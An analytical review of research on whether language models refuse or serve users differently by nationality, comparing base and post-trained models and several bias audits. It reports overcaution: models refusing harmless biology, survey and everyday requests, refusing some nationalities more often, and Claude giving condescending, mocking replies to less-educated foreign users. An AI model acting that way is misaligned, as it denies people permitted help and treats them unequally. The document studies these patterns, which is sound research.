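The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Raising e to the power of the score gives the odds, so 0 means the two answers are equally likely, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

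Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. In English, the base model scored −0.15 on favoring China, or odds of 0.86 to 1, which is not significantly different from even. The chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but that figure compares the chat model with even odds. Compared with the base model, the score rose by 3.06 and the odds rose about 21-fold. This difference is small next to the uncertainty in the chat model's odds, which have a 95% confidence interval between about 8 to 1 and 43 to 1.

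| Chinese model | Base score | Chat score | Odds of favoring China multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 21 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.8 |

The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction of their developer's country or region, with Yi as the exception. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts is significant (p = 0.032), but only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. For the Western models, the count measures only movement away from China. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, disfavored France when questioned in English (−1.46) and favored it only when questioned in French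 (+0.45).

Two of the base models are poor baselines. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either answer letter, and GLM's behaved so differently from the rest that it may already have been trained on instructions. In four of the other five pairs of base and post-trained models, the model shifted in the expected direction after post-training.

The models also had preferences among invented countries. Qwen's chat model favored "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and disfavored "Bretherland" (−1.03), while Mistral's ranked Bretherland first. No sanctions notice mentions either place, so a model can treat a name differently because of how it sounds. If a model refused more users with Persian names, text about sanctions on Iran would be only one possible explanation.

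The base models were not entirely neutral, although the paper's title says that the bias comes from "the Humans, Not the Data". All seven became more favorable to China when questioned in Chinese, with shifts of 0.06 to 0.81, and the chat models' shifts were not reliably larger. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that including Chinese news in continued pretraining changes a model's answers in Chinese. Ceron and colleagues also found that most base models' positions on policy issues matched their training data.

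These results provide little evidence about sanctions, because none of the eight countries tested (China, the United States, Japan, France, Australia, Canada, Venezuela and Indonesia) is under a broad US embargo. Siding with a country is also different from helping its people, since a model could blame China for a border clash and still correct a Chinese student's essay. Qwen's preference for China was smallest in the scenarios about technology and export controls (+0.54, compared with +4.95 for disputes over sovereignty), and when Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, it chose China only about half the time.

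### Refusals at each stage

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys and asked them to answer for each of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and 47 as benign, such as how important family is. Models that had completed post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

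Olmo 3 32B shows how this changed during training. The accuracy score in the table is 1 if the model's answer matches the average answer in the country's survey and 0 if it is as far from that average as the scale allows.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 18.6% | 0.670 |
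| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, while accuracy did not fall. But the base model, in the first row, refused more than twice as often as the next version, even though Zahraei and colleagues write that base models "barely refuse" and that refusals rise from the base model onward.

The likely explanation is that the count includes failures to answer as well as refusals. An AI judge counted a response as a refusal if it declined to give a value on the survey's scale, so a base model that rambles could easily be counted as refusing. Zahraei and colleagues note in an appendix that several early-stage models often gave no answer, but did so about as often for benign questions as for sensitive ones. Most of the 20.5% therefore probably comes from failures to follow the format. A study of nationality would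 have the same problem, so it should compare the gap in refusal rates between Iranian and Portuguese users at each stage, rather than the overall refusal rate.

The judge also made mistakes with later models. Three people reviewed 500 of the responses it had labeled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained an answer. A rule-based check of all the labeled refusals flagged 36.5% as doubtful. Reclassifying those responses reduced the average difference between sensitive and benign questions across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. The main result therefore holds, but the figures for individual models are less certain.

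Zahraei and colleagues suggest that post-training blocks an answer the model could have given, which they call the "alignment veto". When a model refused a sensitive question, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. The answers implied by these probabilities were slightly closer to the survey than the answers models gave freely (accuracy scores of 0.718 and 0.690). The difference disappeared with a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, so it may apply only to the subjects that safety training targets most. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model refuses because it lacks knowledge about a country.

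Refusals also varied by country. Palestine had the highest rate, 35.2%, even though the models' answers for Palestine were the most accurate. The 19.8-point difference that the paper reports between Palestine and Algeria is in accuracy, not refusals. Iran is the only one of the 16 countries under a broad US embargo, so it would have had the highest refusal rate if compliance text were the cause. Palestine's higher rate is only slight evidence against that explanation, because the questions were about values and not about providing a service.

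Mentioning a nationality had a fairly small effect, so most of the refusals had more to do with the question than with the nationality. Across all 26 models, the refusal rate for sensitive questions was 21.8% when the prompt mentioned no country, 24.1% when it told the model to imagine being a citizen of a particular country, and 17.6% when it asked how an average citizen would respond.

In some cases, though, the country did decide the outcome. Tulu 3 8B after DPO refused a question for one country and answered the same question for another in 48 pairs. Copying the model's internal activity from the answered version into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of the pairs, while copying it the other way produced a refusal in only seven. The pairs came from just eight questions, but they show that something in how a model represents a country can trigger a refusal. They don't show whether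 the model learned it from pretraining text or from safety examples.

### The data matters more than the stage

Preference training does not always make a model more cautious. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training stages of two Olmo models. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during preference training (DPO). In Olmo 3 32B Think, which went through the same stages, the preference never appeared. The first model's preference data ranked chat responses, while the second's contrasted strong and weak reasoning. The content of the preference data therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

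Other biases appear at other stages. In a test of hiring decisions, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning made an Olmo model's age bias significantly worse, while DPO and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. If researchers found that a nationality gap first appears at DPO, they would still have to look for country names in the preference data.

Rewording the request may help show where a bias came from. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted a bias when the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, for example which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation.

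The base model was biased on 17.8% of the prompts, and the share rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. But the share of prompts with a bias that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. The fine-tuned model's most persistent answers were also the base model's favorites 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the least persistent. By analogy, if a model refused Iranians more often than other users, pretraining would be a more likely source if the gap persisted across wordings than if it appeared with only one. However, choosing a butterfly is a very different task from deciding whether to help a person, and safety training could also produce refusals that survive rewording.

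### Base models can refuse

Base models refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested three of them on 100 harmful requests, presenting each as part of a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were refusing selectively.

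Recent base models may have learned to refuse requests from chatbot conversations on the web or from data that their developers added. Commenters on the post point out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports a newer test in which base versions of Qwen, Llama and Ministral refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of harmful requests, respectively. A model labeled "base" can therefore have had some assistant training, which makes Qwen a less clean example in Bladon and Bent's comparison.

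Older models are more informative. The first LLaMA model was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release, yet its 7-billion-parameter version refused about half of the harmful requests, often with blunt replies or claims not to understand. One explanation suggested in the discussion is that people very often write "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" on the web. If so, a model can learn a stock refusal from ordinary web text, which is part of what the compliance-text account requires. But people who write that are admitting ignorance rather than refusing to help someone because of nationality.

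Prompt wording has a large effect on how base models respond. Pythia 12B, another model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. A study that tried a single prompt could easily miss a nationality gap in a base model.

### How a hidden association could surface

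The main objection to blaming post-training is that it may activate something the model had already learned. Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusing a harmless request are always 1 higher for Iranian users than for Portuguese users. The base model hardly ever refuses, with log-odds of −9 for Portuguese users and −8 for Iranians. Post-training then raises both by 6, without any reference to nationality. The refusal rate rises from about 0.01% to 5% for Portuguese users and from about 0.03% to 12% for Iranians.

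| Invented example | Portuguese users refused | Iranian users refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.012% | 0.034% | 0.02 points |
| After post-training | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 points |

An audit that counted refusals would find no gap in the base model and a clear one in the chat model, even though post-training had treated both groups alike. Measuring the base model's probability of refusing would reveal the association. Bladon and Bent measured probabilities, so their near-neutral results are evidence against this kind of hidden preference, at least for the countries and questions they tested.

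Their method would miss an association that had no effect on the model's output until post-training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found something like this for harmful requests. They identified a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in chat models, then looked for it in the base versions of four of them. It was strong when the base models processed harmful requests and weak when they processed harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes use of a representation that already exists. (They also state that base models do not refuse, which the later tests contradict.)

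In a base model, this pattern may represent harm more than refusal. A request from an Iranian user might produce the pattern slightly more strongly than the same request from a Portuguese user, and safety training could then turn that difference into refusals. Researchers could measure the difference by giving a base model harmless requests that differ only in the user's nationality, but nobody seems to have done so. Finding a difference would not show that sanctions notices caused it, because news about Iran's nuclear program could create the same association.

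The Pythia-1B experiment shows that the effect of earlier text can appear only after further training. Its safety text raised refusals only after DPO, so an audit that stopped after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the effect.

Post-training can also remove an effect of pretraining. Li and colleagues found that adding safety verdicts to the pretraining text cut successful attacks on their base models from 9.89% to 2.92%, but the benefit did not last when they left the verdicts out of post-training. So if a base model were less helpful to some nationalities, the chat model trained from it would not necessarily be.

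### What stage comparisons can exclude

Comparing a particular model before and after post-training can rule out some explanations for a difference in helpfulness, if the requests differ only in nationality and the base model can follow the format.

| Base model | Chat model | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Post-training is unlikely to have created the whole gap |
| No gap found | Gap | Post-training either created the gap or activated a hidden association |
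| Gap | No gap | Post-training removed or hid the gap, so pretraining text is not making this model refuse some nationalities more |

If a base model is already less helpful to some nationalities, compliance text is not the only possible cause, since censored or missing data could also affect a base model. If the difference appears only after post-training, the result is harder to interpret. A simple lack of knowledge would be less likely, because it should affect the base model too, but either compliance text or safety tuning could still be the cause.

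Researchers could separate those two by controlling what post-training teaches. They could take a base model, such as Olmo 3, and train it on examples of refusals that mention no country, nationality, language or foreign conflict. They would then give it harmless requests on behalf of users from different countries. If the model refused Iranians more often than Portuguese users, across several wordings and training runs, the association with Iran must have come from pretraining. If a gap appeared only after they added safety examples about Iranian weapons or hackers, those examples would be the more likely cause.

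Comparing a model before and after post-training would be much cheaper than pretraining a new one, but the comparison alone could not separate the effects of sanctions notices from those of war reporting. Including Cubans and Yemenis among the users would help, because of the two countries, only Cuba is under the US embargo, while Yemen appears far more often in writing about war.

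## Audits that change the nationality in the request

Comparing training stages is only useful if the model helps some nationalities less than others. Auditors look for such gaps by sending a model the same request many times and changing who is asking or whom the request is about. The pattern of refusals across countries can support one explanation over another, but it can't identify the cause, because none of the auditors below measured or changed the compliance text in the training data.

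### Invented users, 2024

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are now old models. They used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice. They put a short biography of the user before each question and compared the results with the model's answers to the question alone.

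A language model wrote most of the user biographies. Jimmy comes from a small town in Texas, fishes, fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei has the same hobbies but comes from a Russian village and writes in broken English. The educated users include a neuroscientist from Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai.

| User | Claude 3 Opus refused | GPT-4 refused | Llama 3 8B refused |
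|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| Highly educated American | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| Highly educated foreigner | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Less educated American | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Less educated foreigner | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude had a large gap in refusals between foreigners and Americans, and it was mostly among less educated users. The odds of a refusal are p / (1 − p), where p is the refusal rate. For less educated users, the odds were 0.109 / 0.891 = 0.122 for foreigners and 0.0301 / 0.9699 = 0.031 for Americans, an odds ratio of about 3.9. For highly educated users, the odds were 0.0392 for foreigners and 0.0343 for Americans, a ratio of about 1.1.

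Being foreign therefore made little difference unless the user also had little schooling. Among educated users, the gap was 0.45 percentage points, or about eight of the 1,817 questions. Having little schooling roughly tripled foreigners' odds of a refusal but slightly lowered Americans' odds.

The compliance-text account doesn't predict this combination, because sanctions notices apply regardless of education. One of the educated Iranians was a doctoral student at the University of Tehran, and the embargo covers residents of Tehran. But the "foreign" rows pool several countries, including some, such as India, that are not under sanctions, so the average could have hidden a gap that affected only educated Iranians.

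The odds ratio of 3.9 doesn't isolate the effect of nationality either. Many of the foreign biographies, like Alexei's, also signal poor English, so Claude may have responded to the grammar as much as to the country.

### Iranian and Chinese users

If models' helpfulness follows the scope of US legal restrictions on each country, Iranian users should fare worse than Chinese users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared users from Iran, China and the United States, but reported only accuracy, not refusals, by country. For the educated users, they adapted real biographies of doctoral students, replacing the names, countries and universities. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name. The table gives Claude's percentage of correct answers, with the result for the male version first.

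| User | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| Highly educated American | 80.7 / 78.7 | 95.2 / 95.0 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 75.8 / 72.3 | 92.9 / 91.3 |
| Highly educated Chinese | 82.2 / 81.0 | 95.7 / 95.3 |
| Less educated American | 74.4 / 74.8 | 92.3 / 91.6 |
| Less educated Iranian | 74.7 / 72.5 | 79.8 / 80.1 |
| Less educated Chinese | 74.9 / 71.5 | 84.8 / 82.8 |

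Among the educated users, the results follow the order that the compliance-text account predicts. Claude did worse for the Iranians than with no biography, though the drop for the Iranian man on TruthfulQA was significant only at the 10% level. For the Chinese users, it did about as well as with no biography, or better.

The result looks fragile, though. In a separate test, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote another biography of a highly educated Iranian. Claude's scores of 77.4 and 94.8 were not significantly below those with no biography, and its scores for the highly educated American were slightly lower than for the Iranian. Scores on the science questions also fell by 11 to 13 points for less educated Chinese users, fairly close to the drop of about 16 points for less educated Iranians.

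Results from a single biography are also noisy. Llama 3 answered about 90% of the science questions correctly for the educated Americans in the first test, but only 67% for the one in the second. If scores for two Americans with similar education can differ by 20 points, some other detail of the text could easily cause a gap of three or four points between an Iranian and an American. An audit would need dozens of biographies per country, matched across countries so that only the nationality differs.

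The accuracy scores are also percentages of all questions, so a refusal lowers them as much as a wrong answer does. Without a breakdown by country, we cannot tell whether refusals or wrong answers lowered Claude's scores for Iranians. This matters because the compliance-text account mainly predicts refusals.

The user's country had almost no effect on GPT-4. Its scores for highly educated users did not differ significantly from its scores with no biography. It scored two or three points lower on the science questions for less educated users, including Americans. If all three developers trained on similar web text, which is likely but not known, anyone who attributes the effect to compliance text must also explain why only Claude treated Iranians differently.

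### The subjects Claude avoided

For less educated users from Iran and Russia, Claude declined to answer questions on subjects including nuclear power, weapons, drugs, anatomy, women's health, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks. It answered the same questions correctly for other users. One question was about the radioactive process used in both nuclear power plants and one type of bomb. The answer, fission, is in school physics textbooks, so export controls don't cover it.

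Either compliance text or safety tuning could explain the refusals about nuclear power and weapons. The other subjects are hard to connect with sanctions, since an embargo wouldn't stop a company from telling an Iranian which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on. Safety training that linked Iran with terrorism or antisemitism might explain the refusals about 9/11 and Judaism, and an assumption about conservative villagers might explain those about anatomy. None of the refusals quoted in the paper mentions sanctions or the user's location as a legal obstacle.

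Some responses suggest a different cause. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude was apparently playing the person in the biography, who had too little schooling to know the answer. In its annotation of refusals, the paper reports condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated ones. If role-play produced many of these responses, part of the 10.9% has little to do with which users Claude was willing to help. The quoted examples are also not reliably sorted by country, since one refusal listed under Iranian users refers to life in "your Russian village".

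### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this audit on models from 2025 or 2026. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in January 2026, and MIT News reported on it the next month, but its results still covered only the 2024 models.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political survey questions together with 2,700 invented user profiles, which varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. The models shifted their answers toward the user's stated ideology, which affected the answers far more than the other traits did. This is the closest we have to an update on Claude's gap between foreigners and Americans, but it can't show whether the gap persists because the profiles did not vary nationality.

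Some models still refuse many harmless scientific questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on harmless biology requests that used established proteins and published protocols. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while most of the others refused less than 7%. Three slightly older Anthropic models refused about a third, so the rate can more than double between versions from the same developer.

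Such large differences in refusal rates complicate any new audit of nationality. A model that refuses 91.5% of biology requests for everyone cannot refuse Iranians much more often, and one that refuses almost nothing may show no gap either. Auditors would therefore do best to choose requests that the model refuses perhaps a fifth of the time.

### Practical help for North Koreans

The audits so far used exam and survey questions. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, used prompts closer to requests for practical help. They described an American or a North Korean with a history of mental illness to three small open models. One set of 60 prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person or working with them. The other set asked what someone should do about the person's housing, tasks at work, relationships, care or share of community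 resources.

Gemma 3 and Mistral refused nothing. Llama 3.1 8B refused often, and much more often when the person was North Korean.

| Kind of request to Llama 3.1 8B | American | North Korean | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 38 points | 2.15 | 5.1 |
| What someone should do | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 42 points | 1.76 | 24 |

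The gap is smaller for the practical requests than for the others by the ratio of rates, which the paper reports, but almost five times as large by the odds ratio, which I calculated from the counts. The odds ratio shows a larger gap because Llama answered only two of the 60 practical requests about North Koreans, and it is very imprecise with so few answers. The difference in percentage points is about the same for both kinds of request. A comparison between audits can therefore change direction depending on which measure each one reports.

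This is a large gap for a country under a full embargo, and it concerns housing and work, which are closer to the services that compliance text describes. But it is weak evidence that compliance text is the cause, because the only comparison was with Americans. The same gap could appear for Yemenis, or for anyone from a country in the news mainly for its weapons. The model also refused more than half of the practical requests about Americans, which suggests that the mention of mental illness had already made it cautious. Half of the practical prompts asked about declining to help, where a refusal might be the considerate response.

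Refusals were easy to miscount. Llama wrote 20 of its refusals about North Koreans with a curly apostrophe in "can't", so a search for the straight apostrophe missed them. Without a correction, the ratio for practical requests would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, which is reasonable because refusals contain nothing to score. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and ran seven common tools for detecting biased language, but none identified the gap. For most of the tools that could tell responses apart at all, adding the refusals made the model look less biased against North Koreans, because a polite refusal contains no insult. One word list registered a difference, but only because it contained the word "can", which the program had split off from "can't". An earlier audit that reported no bias against a nationality may therefore have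 discarded the refusals that would have shown it.

### Models that play a nationality

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison of countries. It told four models to answer as a person from one of 110 countries and asked what emotion that person would feel in each of 7,665 situations. Each question had three versions, so each model received about 23,000 prompts per country.

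GPT-4o-mini never refused, and Gemma 2 and Mistral almost never did. Llama 3.2 3B refused about 4% of the time overall, most often for the following countries.

| Country played by Llama 3.2 3B | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 27.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 14.8% |
| Iraq | 9.4% |
| Afghanistan | 9.4% |
| Ukraine | 6.3% |
| Somalia | 6.2% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 6.1% |
| Russia | 5.7% |
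| Switzerland | 5.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% |

The situations came from a survey of ordinary people, and many were harmless. When told to answer as a North Korean, Llama refused to name an emotion for getting on a crowded bus or for a father coming home after a long illness.

North Korea's top ranking fits the compliance-text account, but the rest of the list doesn't. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested Cuba, which the US also embargoes, and it is not in the top ten. Llama therefore refused to play a Cuban less often than it refused to play a German. Saudi Arabia, which ranks second, is a US partner under no embargo. Apart from North Korea, the upper part of the list consists mostly of countries that English-language writing associates with war, terrorism or repression, which is roughly what we would expect if safety tuning caused the refusals.

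The study did not include Iran, Syria or Yemen, three of the most useful comparisons. It also tested impersonation rather than help given to a user. A model might decline to impersonate a North Korean because it treats the instruction as a request for a caricature, but still help a North Korean who asked for advice.

Counting refusals by keyword adds noise, because the keywords included "sorry", "don't" and "I do not". In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini, playing a German, began its reply with "Entschuldigung (I'm sorry)" and then named an emotion. The keyword search would have counted that reply as a refusal. Such errors could explain some of the 5% rates lower down the list, but probably not the 27% rate.

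The larger gaps in these last two audits both come from small Llama models, while the other models in each study rarely refused anyone. Llama most likely refuses so often because of Meta's safety training, but that doesn't establish where it learned to treat North Korea as a reason to refuse. The other models could have the same association but refuse too rarely for it to show.

### Questions about a country

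A model can also refuse to discuss a country, regardless of who is asking. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* showed that a lack of data does not force a model to refuse. It tested the models of March 2024 on seven false rumors and six little-known facts about North Korea. The rumors included the discovery of a unicorn lair and the execution of a pop star. Each model received each topic five times per language, in up to three languages.

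Gemini refused 40% of the questions in English and about as many in Chinese and Korean. In English, ChatGPT-3.5 refused 5% and Claude 3 Sonnet 8%. The Chinese model Qwen, tested only in Chinese, refused none. Gemini had the lowest overall accuracy of the three models tested in English, at 46%, but that figure counts refusals as failures. It got 77% of the questions it answered right, compared with 60% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 82% for Claude, so it could probably have answered some of the refused questions correctly.

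Refusals in the study were concentrated on the rumors (57% in English, compared with 20% for the little-known facts), and the three models that work in all the languages refused most often when the rumor was gossip about a named person. A model might be just as reluctant to discuss an alleged sex tape in any other country. The study has no second country for comparison, so it can't show that the models refused because the questions were about North Korea.

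In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) compared countries. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. For the other half, a language model took prompts on subjects sensitive in China and rewrote them for China, the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. They tested seven models, and refusal rates ranged from about 20% for Mixtral to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B.

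The paper concludes that "refusal distributions do not differ across countries", but it also reports that the models refused most often when the setting was China or Russia and least often when it was the United States or France. Both statements can be true if the conclusion is about how the models compare with one another, since a model that refused a lot for one country generally refused a lot for the others. The choice of model affected refusals more than the choice of country did, but the country still had some effect.

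That seems hard to reconcile with the gap of about 62 percentage points that Liu and colleagues found between requests set in China and abroad. The gap remained after they adjusted for the topic, the model and how likely the activity was to mobilize people. Two differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues changed little besides the place names, whereas the other study's rewritten prompts could differ in tone from one country to another. Liu and colleagues also found the large gap only in Chinese-developed models, and most of the seven models in the other study came from Western companies. Even its version of DeepSeek-R1 was a Llama model trained to imitate the original.

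Yadav and colleagues then replaced each prompt with a neutral question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 32.5% to 0.9%. Most refusals therefore depended on what the prompt asked for, not just its subject. This is some evidence against a crude version of the compliance-text account, in which a sanctioned country's name is itself a cue for refusal. However, the neutral questions did not vary nationality or ask for any service.

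### When refusal protects a group

All these comparisons count a refusal as worse service, which is wrong when the request is for abuse. If a model refuses to write insults about Mexicans but agrees to write them about the French, it is treating the French worse, but these comparisons would count it as treating Mexicans worse.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) measured whether refusals depend on the group a request targets. They took 800 harmful requests that could target any group and inserted 41 groups in turn, including 21 nationalities. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using two settings of Gemini's safety filter.

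Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates. Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among those with the lowest. The other nationalities with high refusal rates varied by model: Chinese and Iranian people for GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese for Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians for Gemini.

GPT-4o's high refusal rate for Iranians shows that it was less willing to write abuse about them than about Canadians, not that sanctions text made it less helpful to them. The rates for Mexicans and Ethiopians were also high, and they have no obvious connection with US embargoes. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to protect groups that people often abuse online, and that safety data contains more examples about some of these groups than others.

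Refusals sometimes protect richer countries more, however. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to write false news articles, using the same templates for every country and filling in local names. The model wrote them more often for countries with a lower score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. A model can thus protect one set of countries more when asked for insults and another when asked for false news, so an audit that pools different kinds of request could miss both gaps because they cancel out.

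Safety training that protects a nationality from abuse could also make a model less helpful to people of that nationality. If a model learns to be cautious when a harmful prompt mentions Mexicans, that caution may spread to harmless requests that mention them, as it spread to harmless wording in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. Khorramrouz and Levy did not test harmless requests, but a follow-up could, using the same 21 nationalities plus Cubans. If the safety-tuning account is right, a model that often refuses to insult Mexicans will also be less likely to help a Mexican with a tax form or a server. If the compliance-text account is right, the model will be clearly less helpful to Cubans but not to Mexicans.

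## Audits that change the local law or the prompt language

If text about sanctions can teach a model to refuse people, text about other laws should be able to affect its answers too. Some countries punish people for criticizing their rulers, and models have presumably trained on plenty of text about these laws. An audit can keep the user the same, vary the country whose ruler the user wants to criticize, and test whether the model refuses more often when that country punishes such criticism. This bears on sanctions only by analogy, because sanctions restrict whom a company may serve rather than what people may say.

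### Speech laws, tested from Australia

The main audit of this kind is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the board sent seven requests to ten models from six developers. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two asked the model to justify violence or write a violent limerick.

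The requests covered ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the board named four targets: an office, a person, an institution and the government in general. It repeated each request five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and got 13,524 responses it could classify. The board switched off the cloud platforms' optional content filters. It sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia, so differences in the user's language or location can't explain the results.

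The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The odds of refusal calculated from these averages were about 3.2 times as high for the restrictive countries. The board's estimate is higher, at 8.6 times, because its statistical method allows each model a different baseline refusal rate. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1), which is unsurprising with only ten jurisdictions.

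The average hides large differences between models. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

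Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same developer and were probably trained on much of the same web text, yet only one of them refused anything here. Training on text about speech laws is evidently not enough to make a model refuse, so later training must at least partly determine whether it does.

The board found no such gap when it asked for opinions, with the models refusing 41% of the time for both groups of countries. That counts against a simple version of the learned-law explanation, since a model that treated criticism of Thailand's king as forbidden should also hesitate to say whether he has done a good job. But several models had little room to show a gap. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused to give an opinion, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were reluctant to give one about any country. Two other models had sizable gaps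 in opposite directions, which partly canceled out in the average. Requests involving violence were even less informative, because the models refused more than 90% of them for both groups.

### Law, caution or company policy

Refusals did not follow the law closely. Turkey enforces these laws, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the board requested against President Erdogan. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. This looks more like general caution about a tense international dispute than an effect of censored Chinese text, because Chinese state media criticize Taiwan's government freely.

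Caution could also explain much of the gap between restrictive and permissive countries. Protesters can go to prison in restrictive countries, so a model trained to avoid harm might answer more cautiously about them even if it had never learned to treat their laws as binding. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of the accompanying explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick often gave this answer, but whenever it took a position on supporting a restrictive government, it opposed doing so, usually citing human rights. Its answers about protest therefore apparently reflected the danger to protesters rather than support for the government.

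The flyer request makes the result harder to interpret because it began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A reasonable reading is that someone would hand out the flyer there, where doing so might be illegal and dangerous. The Oversight Board argues that models extend restrictive laws to places where those laws don't apply, and gives the example of a demonstration in Brisbane about events in China, but it didn't test a request like that. Nearly every model that refused any critical material refused flyers more often than limericks, which also suggests that the prospect of a real protest mattered. Asking for a flyer for a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra would help show whether models refuse because of the danger in Thailand or refuse to criticize the king anywhere.

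Developers may also have taught their models to respect local law. The board points out that several developers' terms of use prohibit users from breaking it. The companies have not explained the refusals. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports for Fortune that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

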